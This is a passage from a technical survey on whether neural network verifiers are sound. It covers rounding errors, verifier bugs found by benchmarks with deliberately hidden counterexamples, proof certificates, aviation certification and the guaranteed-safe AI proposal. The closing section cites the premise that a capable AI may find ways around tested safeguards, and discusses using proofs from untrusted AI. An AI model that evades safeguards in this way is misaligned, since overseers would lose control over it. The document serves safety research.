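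For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to meet the limits on the input exactly. They ran each one through a fixed version of the standard software on a processor and checked the output. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and overruled any "holds" answer. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample was labelled "correct with tolerance". The tool that produced it got full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise other tools. On the worked network, (1.24996, 0) would earn this label, and a tool that proved robustness would also keep its points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score, but a counterexample accepted with tolerance no longer establishes that the property is false.

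The new rule makes the judging reproducible, but the ambiguity remains because the reference program also rounds, and another program could put the same input on the other side of the boundary.

### Rounding outwards

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary, to allow for floating-point errors, gives no guarantee, because nobody has shown how much larger the ball must be and an attacker can amplify the errors. A sound verification method has to bound these errors.

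Interval arithmetic can do this with directed rounding. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the stored interval contains the exact one. In the example at ε = 1.24999988, it would round the largest possible score of class B up to at least 2.5, and the false proof would fail. If the verifier follows the same operations in the same order and precision as the program, the intervals also contain every value the program can compute. A program that adds numbers in a different order needs its own analysis or an extra allowance for error.

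PyRAT uses directed rounding on CPUs. On GPUs it relies on the PyTorch library, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction, so the guarantee that directed rounding provides is lost, as Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. PyRAT's developers chose a machine without a GPU for the 2025 competition and one with a GPU in 2026, so some of its recent answers may lack this guarantee.

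Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outwards on a GPU. It keeps an interval for every value in the network and uses each equation in both directions. From z = x + y, for example, it can also tighten x using z − y. On the worked network at ε = 1, it can begin as Reluplex does, by deriving from the condition h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 that both neurons output at least 0.5. It then continues with intervals alone:

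1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0.5. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Both neurons are now at most 1.5, so each must be at least 1. This forces x2 to be 0.
3. Both neurons are then at most 1, and their sum is at most 2, which contradicts the condition.

If the intervals stop shrinking without a contradiction, JET splits them. It stops splitting a box once its sides are narrower than 0.000001, so it can return "unknown" in borderline cases. Tsao and Talbot describe their results as preliminary. They tested JET on a competition benchmark of networks that encode logical formulas with known answers, and report that several leading verifiers gave unsound results while JET did not.

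Mixed-integer encodings can include rounding too. Instead of requiring z1 = x1 + x2, the verifier allows any z1 with

x1 + x2 − δ ≤ z1 ≤ x1 + x2 + δ,

where δ is the largest possible rounding error. Three additions round in the worked network, so a proof requires an exact margin above 3δ. With 32-bit numbers, δ is at most 0.00000012 here, and the false proof at ε = 1.24999988 again fails. The optimiser that solves the encoding must also be sound. Jia and Rinard note that exact optimisers exist but would probably be too slow, while optimisers that round conservatively are more practical. FMIPVerify combines mixed-integer programming with intervals to cover rounding. According to Murray, its tests used pictures of only 7 by 7 pixels.

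### Lipschitz certificates for rounded networks

Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz certificate. The rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because moving the input by a tiny amount can make the output jump by a whole rounding step. Murray therefore keeps the constant K of the exact network and requires, for each rival class,

computed margin at x − K·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

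E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and E₂ bounds the same difference at any other point in the ball. The certifier calculates both bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most its Lipschitz constant and adds rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format. The bounds hold for any order of summation.

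E₁ and E₂ are worst-case values and are often far too high. Before deployment, a developer can get a smaller allowance that is still sound by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far its 32-bit values deviate from the 64-bit ones at x. The table shows certified accuracy in percent. GPUPoly is a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding, and it was tested on L∞ balls that lie inside Murray's L2 balls.

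| Data | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit with measurement | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the change that the certificate must cover stays small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which makes its vector long compared with that change. The network's size does not explain the loss, since a network of the same design lost about one point on a 62-class version of the character data. GPUPoly loses more because it adds an allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply through the layers.

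The Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after at most a few minutes of preparation per network. It also rejected every false certificate in Murray's earlier experiments. With 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding error did not reduce the number of images certified. With 16-bit arithmetic, neither method certified any images, although many devices use such short formats to save time and memory. The theory does not cover processors that fuse several operations into one, or activation functions whose own computation involves rounding, such as the sigmoid.

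### Checking the network as a program

Another approach is to verify the code that runs. Bounded model checking, a method for ordinary software, looks for an execution of a program that violates a stated condition within a fixed number of steps. The worked network at ε = 1.2 looks like this in C, with "any_float" standing for an arbitrary input:

```
float w[2][2] = {{1, 1}, {1, -1}};
float x[2] = {any_float(), any_float()};
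assume(fabsf(x[0]) <= 1.2f && fabsf(x[1]) <= 1.2f);

float b = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
  float z = w[i][0] * x[0] + w[i][1] * x[1];
  b = b + (z > 0 ? z : 0);
}
assert(b < 2.5f);
```

A model checker proceeds in three steps:

1. It unrolls the loop by writing out its body once for each neuron. In general, a limit on the number of repetitions could hide an error that occurs later. In a feedforward network every loop has a fixed length, so the unrolled program is complete.
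2. It encodes every operation bit by bit. Each 32-bit number becomes 32 true-or-false variables. An addition becomes a logical formula that aligns the two numbers, adds their digits and rounds the result as the processor would.
3. It adds the condition that the final assertion fails and passes the whole formula to a solver. A solution is an input on which this program really gives the wrong answer. If there is none, the program is robust on the ball.

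With ε set to 1.24999988, the solver could return (1.24999988, 1), the input that exact verifiers miss. The method can also find ordinary programming errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Its proof applies to the C code with standard rounding, so the proof may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler reorders additions for speed.

The formulas become very large. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers requires multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers, which starts with 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. If one factor is a known weight, about half of these disappear. A fully connected network with 170,000 weights still has almost 50 million of them, not counting the additions.

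QNNVerifier translates networks into C and verifies the code with ESBMC, a bounded model checker. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench, a collection of neural network programs for testing program verifiers. Its largest networks have 170,000 parameters. Murray reports that current verifiers solve few of its problems.

### Quantised and binarised networks

Rounding errors are easier to handle if the network uses whole numbers. A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values as short integers, often with 8 bits, and many phones and small devices run such networks. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so a verifier can reproduce the program's results exactly.

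Quantisation changes the function a network computes, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised one. Suppose a device rounds h1 and h2 in the worked network to whole numbers. At ε = 1.05, the original network has a margin of at least 0.4. At the input (1.05, 0.5), its hidden neurons output 1.55 and 0.55, which the device rounds to 2 and 1. Class B then scores 3 and wins. The verifier therefore has to analyse the quantised network, including each rounding step.

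Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get exact results even on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of a number s and all weights are multiples of a number t, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s·t. If the hardware's error is always less than half of s·t, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s·t gives the exact result. For example, with s = t = 1/64, the multiples are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding removes any error below 0.00012.

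In theory, exact verification can be even harder for quantised networks than over the real numbers, where it is NP-complete. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification also refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that it is larger than NP. The hardness result applies only when the number of bits is part of the input. A short input can then specify numbers with a million bits, which would make a counterexample far longer than the input. With 8-bit numbers, a counterexample is short and running the network confirms it, so the problem remains in NP.

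Binarised networks are the extreme case of quantisation, allowing only the values 1 and −1. A neuron counts the inputs that match its weights and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold, such as three out of five. Logical formulas can express this rule directly, so a solver for such formulas can be both sound and complete without any arithmetic on fractions.

The competition's traffic sign networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, several times more than the largest networks in NeuroCodeBench. Two of them include a few hundred to a few thousand real-valued parameters for normalisation, and they classify 95.28% and 96.45% of German traffic signs correctly. The only fully binary one reaches 81.54%, although it also works with smaller pictures. α,β-CROWN has an 80% success rate on this benchmark, but it treats these networks like any others and calculates in floating-point arithmetic,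 so its results do not show that exact verification works at this size.

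## How can a verifier's answer be checked, and what do theorem provers add?

Unlike a "violated" answer, a "holds" answer usually comes with nothing a user can check, so accepting it means trusting the whole verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them.

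### How often are verifiers wrong?

In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and "violated" answers without a valid counterexample together, so the totals do not show how many were false proofs.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 errors on safeNLP |
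| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated car pictures |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's error total is a poor measure of its soundness. Its developer blames the errors on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and none of its counterexamples was valid. On safeNLP, Agate made 661 errors and the best tools found 662 real counterexamples, so it probably found nearly all of them but wrote them out incorrectly.

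The counts can also miss false proofs, because the organisers detect a wrong "holds" answer only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou answered "holds" on every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Its answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

One way to check a verifier is to run it on problems with known answers. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each, and translated each formula into a network, much as in the proofs of NP-hardness. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly in 2026. But these networks have only one hidden layer and simple weights, so they test only a small part of a verifier's code.

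### Hidden counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks would miss. They chose a random point near the edge of a perturbation ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a very small margin. At the same time, they trained against PGD attacks so that the rest of the ball kept the right class. These two goals conflict, and training against one attack often made another succeed again, so each training step used the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data.

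The benchmark keeps only the planted counterexamples that AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks, each taking 10 to 75 input values. In the two networks examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point. The benchmark also includes inputs without planted counterexamples, so a developer cannot assume that the right answer is always "violated".

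They then tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. Five networks led to false proofs:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False "holds" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9, NeuralSAT 9 |
| Tanh activations, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | Marabou (2023) 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | Marabou (2023) 9 |
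| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | Marabou (2023) 10 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on neurons. When splitting on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN gave six false answers on the second network and NeuralSAT gave three.

Both tools inherited the same bug from auto_LiRPA, the library that computes their bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the mean of each window. auto_LiRPA computed the correct bounds only if the window moved by exactly its own width, and otherwise gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it used the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

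α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all rely on auto_LiRPA, so one faulty calculation can lead all three to the same wrong answer. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT was therefore no evidence that their answers were right. However, no tool gave a false proof on the convolutional or fully connected networks that used only ReLUs and no pooling. The bugs were in less common operations, which fewer people had tested.

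The competition now has its own version of SoundnessBench. According to the report by Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in 2025 contained a counterexample, so a "holds" answer almost certainly meant a bug. The 2026 version also includes provable instances, and five tools proved the same 14. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 instances correctly and Vibecheck 53, but Vibecheck won the benchmark because α,β-CROWN lost 150 points for its one error.

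A verifier can also test itself while it runs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within the limits it has computed. In the worked network at ε = 1, suppose a bug gave limits of −1 and 1 for x1 + x2. The sample (0.9, 0.8) gives 1.7, which exposes the error. This test takes little computation, but like the benchmarks it can only reveal bugs, not rule them out. Confirming a particular "holds" answer requires a proof that a second program can check.

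### Farkas certificates

In each case of a branch-and-bound search, the verifier has to show that a set of linear constraints has no solution. It can record the proof as a list of nonnegative multipliers, one for each constraint. If multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results cancels all the variables and leaves a false statement, the constraints cannot all be true. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear constraints has no solution.

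Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, gives the condition in matrix form. For constraints Av ≤ b, a certificate is a list of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

If some v satisfied the constraints, then 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible.

Consider the worked network at ε = 1, in the case where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. The first neuron then outputs x1 + x2 and the second outputs zero, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

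x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5
1 ≥ x1
1 ≥ x2

Adding the three lines gives x1 + x2 + 2 ≥ 2.5 + x1 + x2, which simplifies to 0 ≥ 0.5. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1). A certificate for the whole ball needs one such list for each of the three cases from the branch-and-bound proof:

| Case | Constraints with their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1 × (h2 ≥ 2.5), 1 × (½(x1 − x2) + 1 ≥ h2), ½ × (1 ≥ x1), ½ × (x2 ≥ −1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
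| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 1 × (x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5), 1 × (1 ≥ x1), 1 × (1 ≥ x2) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 1 × (2·x1 ≥ 2.5), 2 × (1 ≥ x1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that each constraint follows from the network and the ball, and that the sums are right. It does not have to search for anything. In the first case, the constraints to confirm include the upper line for the second ReLU, which is valid because z2 lies between −2 and 2. At ε = 1.3, the same multipliers give 0 ≥ −0.1 in the second case, which is true, so they do not produce a contradiction. No other multipliers would work either, because that case now contains counterexamples such as (1.3, 1.3).

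### Proofs from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce such certificates in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did so. The multipliers are a by-product of the simplex method, which adds multiples of equations to each other. For each equation that simplex derives, the program records the multipliers applied to the original equations. When a derived equation contradicts the limits on its variables, its recorded multipliers are the certificate.

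Marabou tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a run, and storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and another for its upper bound, and update a list when its bound changes. Some deductions follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from the equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou stores these deductions as lemmas, and the checker accepts only those that follow a fixed list of rules.

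Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou proved 113 of the 180 queries. Together, these proofs had more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected the certificates for only 77 cases, in 16 of the queries, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. Isac and colleagues passed those cases to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It proved each one in under 20 seconds, which confirmed that Marabou's answers were right despite the rejected certificates.

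Producing the certificates increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the original query. But the certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins, so a bug there could go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening limits because these could not yet produce certificates.

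### How large do certificates get?

A counterexample is always short, but a proof of robustness can be very long. If every robust network had a certificate of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

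Certificates can also become impractically large on networks that verifiers handle well. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN needed roughly 200,000 branches per property. If a proof had that many final cases and each case's certificate needed 5,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, the multipliers alone would take up 8 gigabytes.

Researchers have tried three ways to make certificates smaller or easier to produce. The first is to delete the many lemmas that a solver learns but that play no part in the final contradictions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary steps made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer.

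Another way is to prove the property on a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. This needs two certificates, one that the smaller network has the property and one that its possible outputs include all of the original's. Existing tools such as Marabou can produce the first, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* develops a method for producing the second.

Duong and colleagues use a format that leaves out the multipliers and records only the tree of ReLU states that the verifier split on. For the worked network, it would list the three cases in the table above, and the checker would have to prove each of them again. The record is compact and doesn't depend on the verifier's internal methods, so they were able to add it to two different verifiers. The checker has about 800 lines of code. They tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which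 had several thousand neurons and millions of parameters. But the checker needs its own solver, which the user has to trust.

Certificates can also speed up the search. A certificate shows which ReLU states a contradiction depends on, and *PICID* (2025) uses this information to learn conflicts in Marabou.

Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code was written by an AI agent, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote the program that found it.

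### Who checks the checker?

A checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it can also have bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It can therefore make the kind of rounding errors it is supposed to catch.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and interactive theorem prover. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version, which already rebuilt Marabou's proof tree and checked its final cases one by one. In the newer work, Imandra also checks proofs about the checker's own code, including the version of Farkas' lemma it relies on. The aim is to prove that any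 certificate the checker accepts is correct.

With such a theorem, users no longer have to trust Marabou's search or its arithmetic. They still have to trust Imandra and make sure that the query in the certificate describes the right network and property. The size of the certificates also limits what the checker can handle. Isac and colleagues' certificates were for networks with 300 ReLUs.

### Verified Lipschitz certifiers

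Some verifiers are simple enough to prove correct as a whole, so they need no certificates. Tobler and colleagues did this for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025). They used Dafny, a programming language in which the developer states what each part of a program must do and a built-in tool proves that it does.

The certifier bounds how fast the margin between two classes can change by multiplying upper bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants in the L2 norm. For the last layer, it uses an upper bound on the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. The Dafny proof first shows that the bound is correct for a network with only the last layer. It then shows that if the bound is correct for the later layers, multiplying it by the bound for the layer before them gives a correct bound for the longer network.

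In the worked network, both factors are √2. The certifier calculates with fractions, which cannot represent √2 exactly, so it has to use a slightly larger number. If it used 1.4143 for each factor, it would certify a radius of about 1.2498 instead of the true radius of 1.25.

Tobler and colleagues tested their certifier on classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures. According to Murray, its exact calculation of the layer bounds is too slow for much larger networks. The Dafny proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates from this certifier in the experiments with rounding, where the program satisfied its theorem but the network did not meet that assumption.

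Murray's own certifier has the opposite gap. Its theory covers rounding in the network, and Murray proved the results in Rocq, an interactive prover formerly called Coq. The proof assumes some standard facts about matrix norms but otherwise adds no assumptions to those of Rocq and the mathematical library it uses. But the program that certified the images is a separate Python implementation, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. The program also handled all 500,000 test inputs of a classifier for tabular data.

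AI tools wrote much of the Rocq proof under Murray's direction. Murray then checked the definitions, assumptions and main theorems by hand. The proof steps didn't need manual review because Rocq checks them, but Rocq cannot check whether a definition matches its intended meaning.

### Using a network inside a larger proof

Interactive provers can also connect a property of a network to a property of the system that contains it. A robustness verifier might prove that a steering network's output stays within certain limits, but the engineer wants to know that the car stays on the road. Proving this involves the car's motion and an unlimited number of time steps, which network verifiers do not handle.

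Vehicle is a specification language in which the user writes the requirement on the network once. Vehicle translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and into a statement in the interactive prover Agda, where the user can build a larger proof on it. In one example, a small steering network has to keep a car on the road in a crosswind. Agda checks the proof about the car but assumes the statement about the network, so the result holds only if Marabou's answer and Vehicle's translation are correct. Marabou also limits how large the network can be.

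Other researchers define the network itself inside the prover. In 2023, Brucker and Stell presented tools that import trained networks into Isabelle/HOL and prove safety or correctness properties there. These proofs rely on the prover's small core instead of an external verifier, but the imported definition must still match the network that runs.

### When the exported file differs from the model

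A correct proof is of little use if it concerns the wrong network. Developers usually train a model in PyTorch, export it to a format such as ONNX and give the exported file to the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the file can differ from the model. One common export method runs the model on a sample input and records the operations it performs. If the model contains a choice between two calculations, the file may include only the one the sample used.

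Suppose the program for the worked network has an extra rule that returns class B whenever x1 is above 1.1. If a developer exports the program using the sample (0, 0), the file contains only the ordinary calculation, without the extra rule. At ε = 1.2, a verifier correctly proves that the file is robust, with a margin of at least 0.1, but the real program returns class B at (1.15, 0).

Smaller mismatches can cause the same problem. The exporter and the verifier may differ on how to pad the edges of an image, which words a transformer should ignore, or whether the model is in training mode. Different versions of ONNX can also define the same operation differently. The error in auto_LiRPA's pooling layers was similar, because the library analysed a different operation from the one in the network.

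TorchLean avoids the export step by letting developers define and train networks in Lean, an interactive prover that is also a programming language. It translates the network into a graph of basic operations with an exact mathematical meaning, then uses this one graph to run the network, calculate gradients and compute bounds. The graph can use real numbers for a proof, 32-bit numbers for execution or intervals for verification. An array's type also includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network with mismatched layers before running it.

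In TorchLean, George and colleagues prove in Lean that, for the operations they support, the gradients are correct if the rule for each operation is correct. TorchLean also checks interval and CROWN bounds. An external verifier can do the heavy computation needed to find good bounds, and TorchLean then checks its results against the graph. George and colleagues tested this on robustness and control problems, including some in the competition's formats.

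Some parts remain outside the proof. When a network runs on a GPU, TorchLean calls unverified GPU code, which George and colleagues explicitly mark as a boundary of the proof. A network trained in PyTorch has to be imported, which brings back the risk of a mismatch. To get the full guarantee, a developer therefore has to run the network through the parts of TorchLean that the proofs cover, which exclude the fast GPU code that large models need.

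## What are these proofs good for in aviation and in AI safety?

Aircraft makers must show regulators that their software meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. They now want to use machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering cannot easily solve. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example.

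Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the usual evidence does not work for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement and check that their tests run all of the code. But nobody chose a network's individual weights to meet a requirement, and tests easily reach full coverage because the same few loops run for every input. The manufacturer therefore needs another way to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

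### The Collins remaining-life network

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has published a realistic test case. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. Its input is a series of sensor-based measurements from a recent period, and its output is a single number. With a good estimate, mechanics can replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. There are three versions, all convolutional ReLU networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 input values. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property to verify:

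- **Robustness:** between 2 and 16 input values around a test point may change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate may change only by a limited amount.
- **Monotonicity:** when an indicator of wear shifts by 5% to 20% towards more damage, the estimated life must not increase.
- **Range:** if the inputs lie within given limits, the estimate must lie within an expected range.

The worked network can illustrate all three if we read 2.5 − h1 − h2 as the remaining life in thousands of hours and x1 as an indicator of wear. Around (0, 0), changing each input by at most 0.1 lowers the estimate by at most 0.2, or 200 hours. Increasing x1 never increases the estimate, because neither hidden neuron's output can fall when x1 rises. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons are active, so the estimate is 2.5 − 2·x1, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Monotonicity would fail if x2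 also measured wear, because moving from (0, −0.5) to (0, 0) would then mean more wear but raise the estimate from 2 to 2.5.

The 2026 competition included 62 problems about the Collins networks. Seven tools solved all of them, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Each counterexample gives the engineers a specific input to examine, though it does not necessarily reveal a defect, since a 40% change in 16 measurements may be a good reason to change the estimate.

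The engineers' requirements are global, meaning they apply to every input the network might receive. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) replaces them with local properties at the points of a test dataset. It combines abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for a counterexample. The proofs cover only inputs near a test point, and the paper leaves for future work how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

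Collins has also worked on covering the whole input space. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, the company describes dividing the space into regions and proving for each that the network's error stays below a threshold. This works only for networks with few inputs, because dividing five inputs into 20 intervals each gives 3.2 million regions, and 400 inputs would give 20⁴⁰⁰.

A box around the permitted inputs includes combinations that never occur, such as a high reading from one sensor and a low reading from another when the two always rise together. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu of Collins proposes approximating the permitted inputs with a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains a given collection of points. Existing verifiers can handle this shape directly.

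### How a proof enters a certification argument

Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the remaining-life network to study how proofs could support certification. According to EASA's summary of *IPC Project ForMuLA*, their 2023 report concludes that formal methods can help show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended. These correspond to objectives in EASA's guidance. For the Collins network, the argument would run as follows:

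1. The engineers state a requirement, such as that small measurement errors must not greatly change the estimate.
2. They express it as a mathematical property and choose the inputs for which it must hold.
3. A verifier proves the property for those inputs or finds a counterexample.
4. The engineers use the proofs as evidence for a certification objective, together with evidence that the training data are adequate and that the program on the aircraft behaves like the verified network.

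The ForMuLA project used statistical methods to check data quality, which proofs about a network cannot establish. It demonstrated its approach on a network for maintenance on the ground, where an error has less immediate consequences than in flight. EASA says that the tools need to scale better, and the project's report recommends no particular tool.

Aviation engineers and verification researchers use "robustness" differently. In Cofer's account, "stability" concerns small changes around training inputs and is what verification researchers call local robustness. "Robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is designed for. A proof about a perturbation ball therefore supports a claim of stability but may provide no evidence of robustness in the aviation sense.

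Verification can also reveal unintended behaviour. Cofer reports a Marabou analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### Aviation guidance in late 2026

EASA's main guidance is the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for EASA, the guidance covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. It extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training the model, and verifying both the trained model and the version that will run on the aircraft. EASA is using the study's results in its rulemaking on AI.

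A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has worked on machine learning since 2019 and is still preparing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish these development and assurance guidelines in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Cofer's outline of the planned process, from 2023, requires evidence that the trained model generalises and is stable and robust. It also requires evidence that the implementation preserves the model's properties. How much is needed depends on the consequences of a failure:

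| Type of network | Cofer's proposed approach |
|---|---|
| Any network whose failure has only minor effects | Test it as a black box, possibly with information about its data and design |
| A simple network with a few well-defined inputs | Allow it even for the most critical functions if there is evidence that it has no unintended behaviour |
| A complex network, such as one that processes camera images, in a critical function | It cannot yet meet the objectives |

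The three ways to provide this evidence for the simple networks are formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning, and extremely dense training and test data. NASA also lists formal methods among possible evidence for certification, but does not say how much evidence would be enough. In aviation, formal proofs are most useful for the small networks that current tools can handle.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

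Some researchers want to use proofs on a much larger scale, to make sure that highly capable AI systems cannot cause catastrophes. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set out one version in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their argument has four main premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI may find a way around safeguards that people have only tested, but it cannot do what mathematics or physics rules out.
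2. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust.
3. AI will soon be good enough at mathematics and programming to produce the necessary proofs. It could also extract the algorithms that neural networks have learned and rewrite them as code that is easier to verify.
4. Secure hardware can refuse to run any program that lacks a valid proof of compliance.

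They conclude that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Another co-author, Clark Barrett, also helped develop Reluplex. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The result can be a quantified guarantee of the form

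probability of an unacceptable outcome, according to the world model ≤ δ.

A simple example is a controller that keeps a car in its lane. Let d be the car's distance from the centre in metres, and suppose the lane's edge is 1.5 metres from the centre. The world model predicts the next distance as 1.2·d − u + w, where u is the steering correction and w is the effect of wind, at most 0.5 in either direction. A small ReLU network computes u = ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d), which equals d, so the next distance is 0.2·d + w. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it will be within 0.7 metres after one step. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves the lane. But if the wind's real effect is 1.3, a car that starts at the centre is 1.3 metres away after one step and 1.56 after two, which puts it outside the lane even though the proof about the model is still correct.

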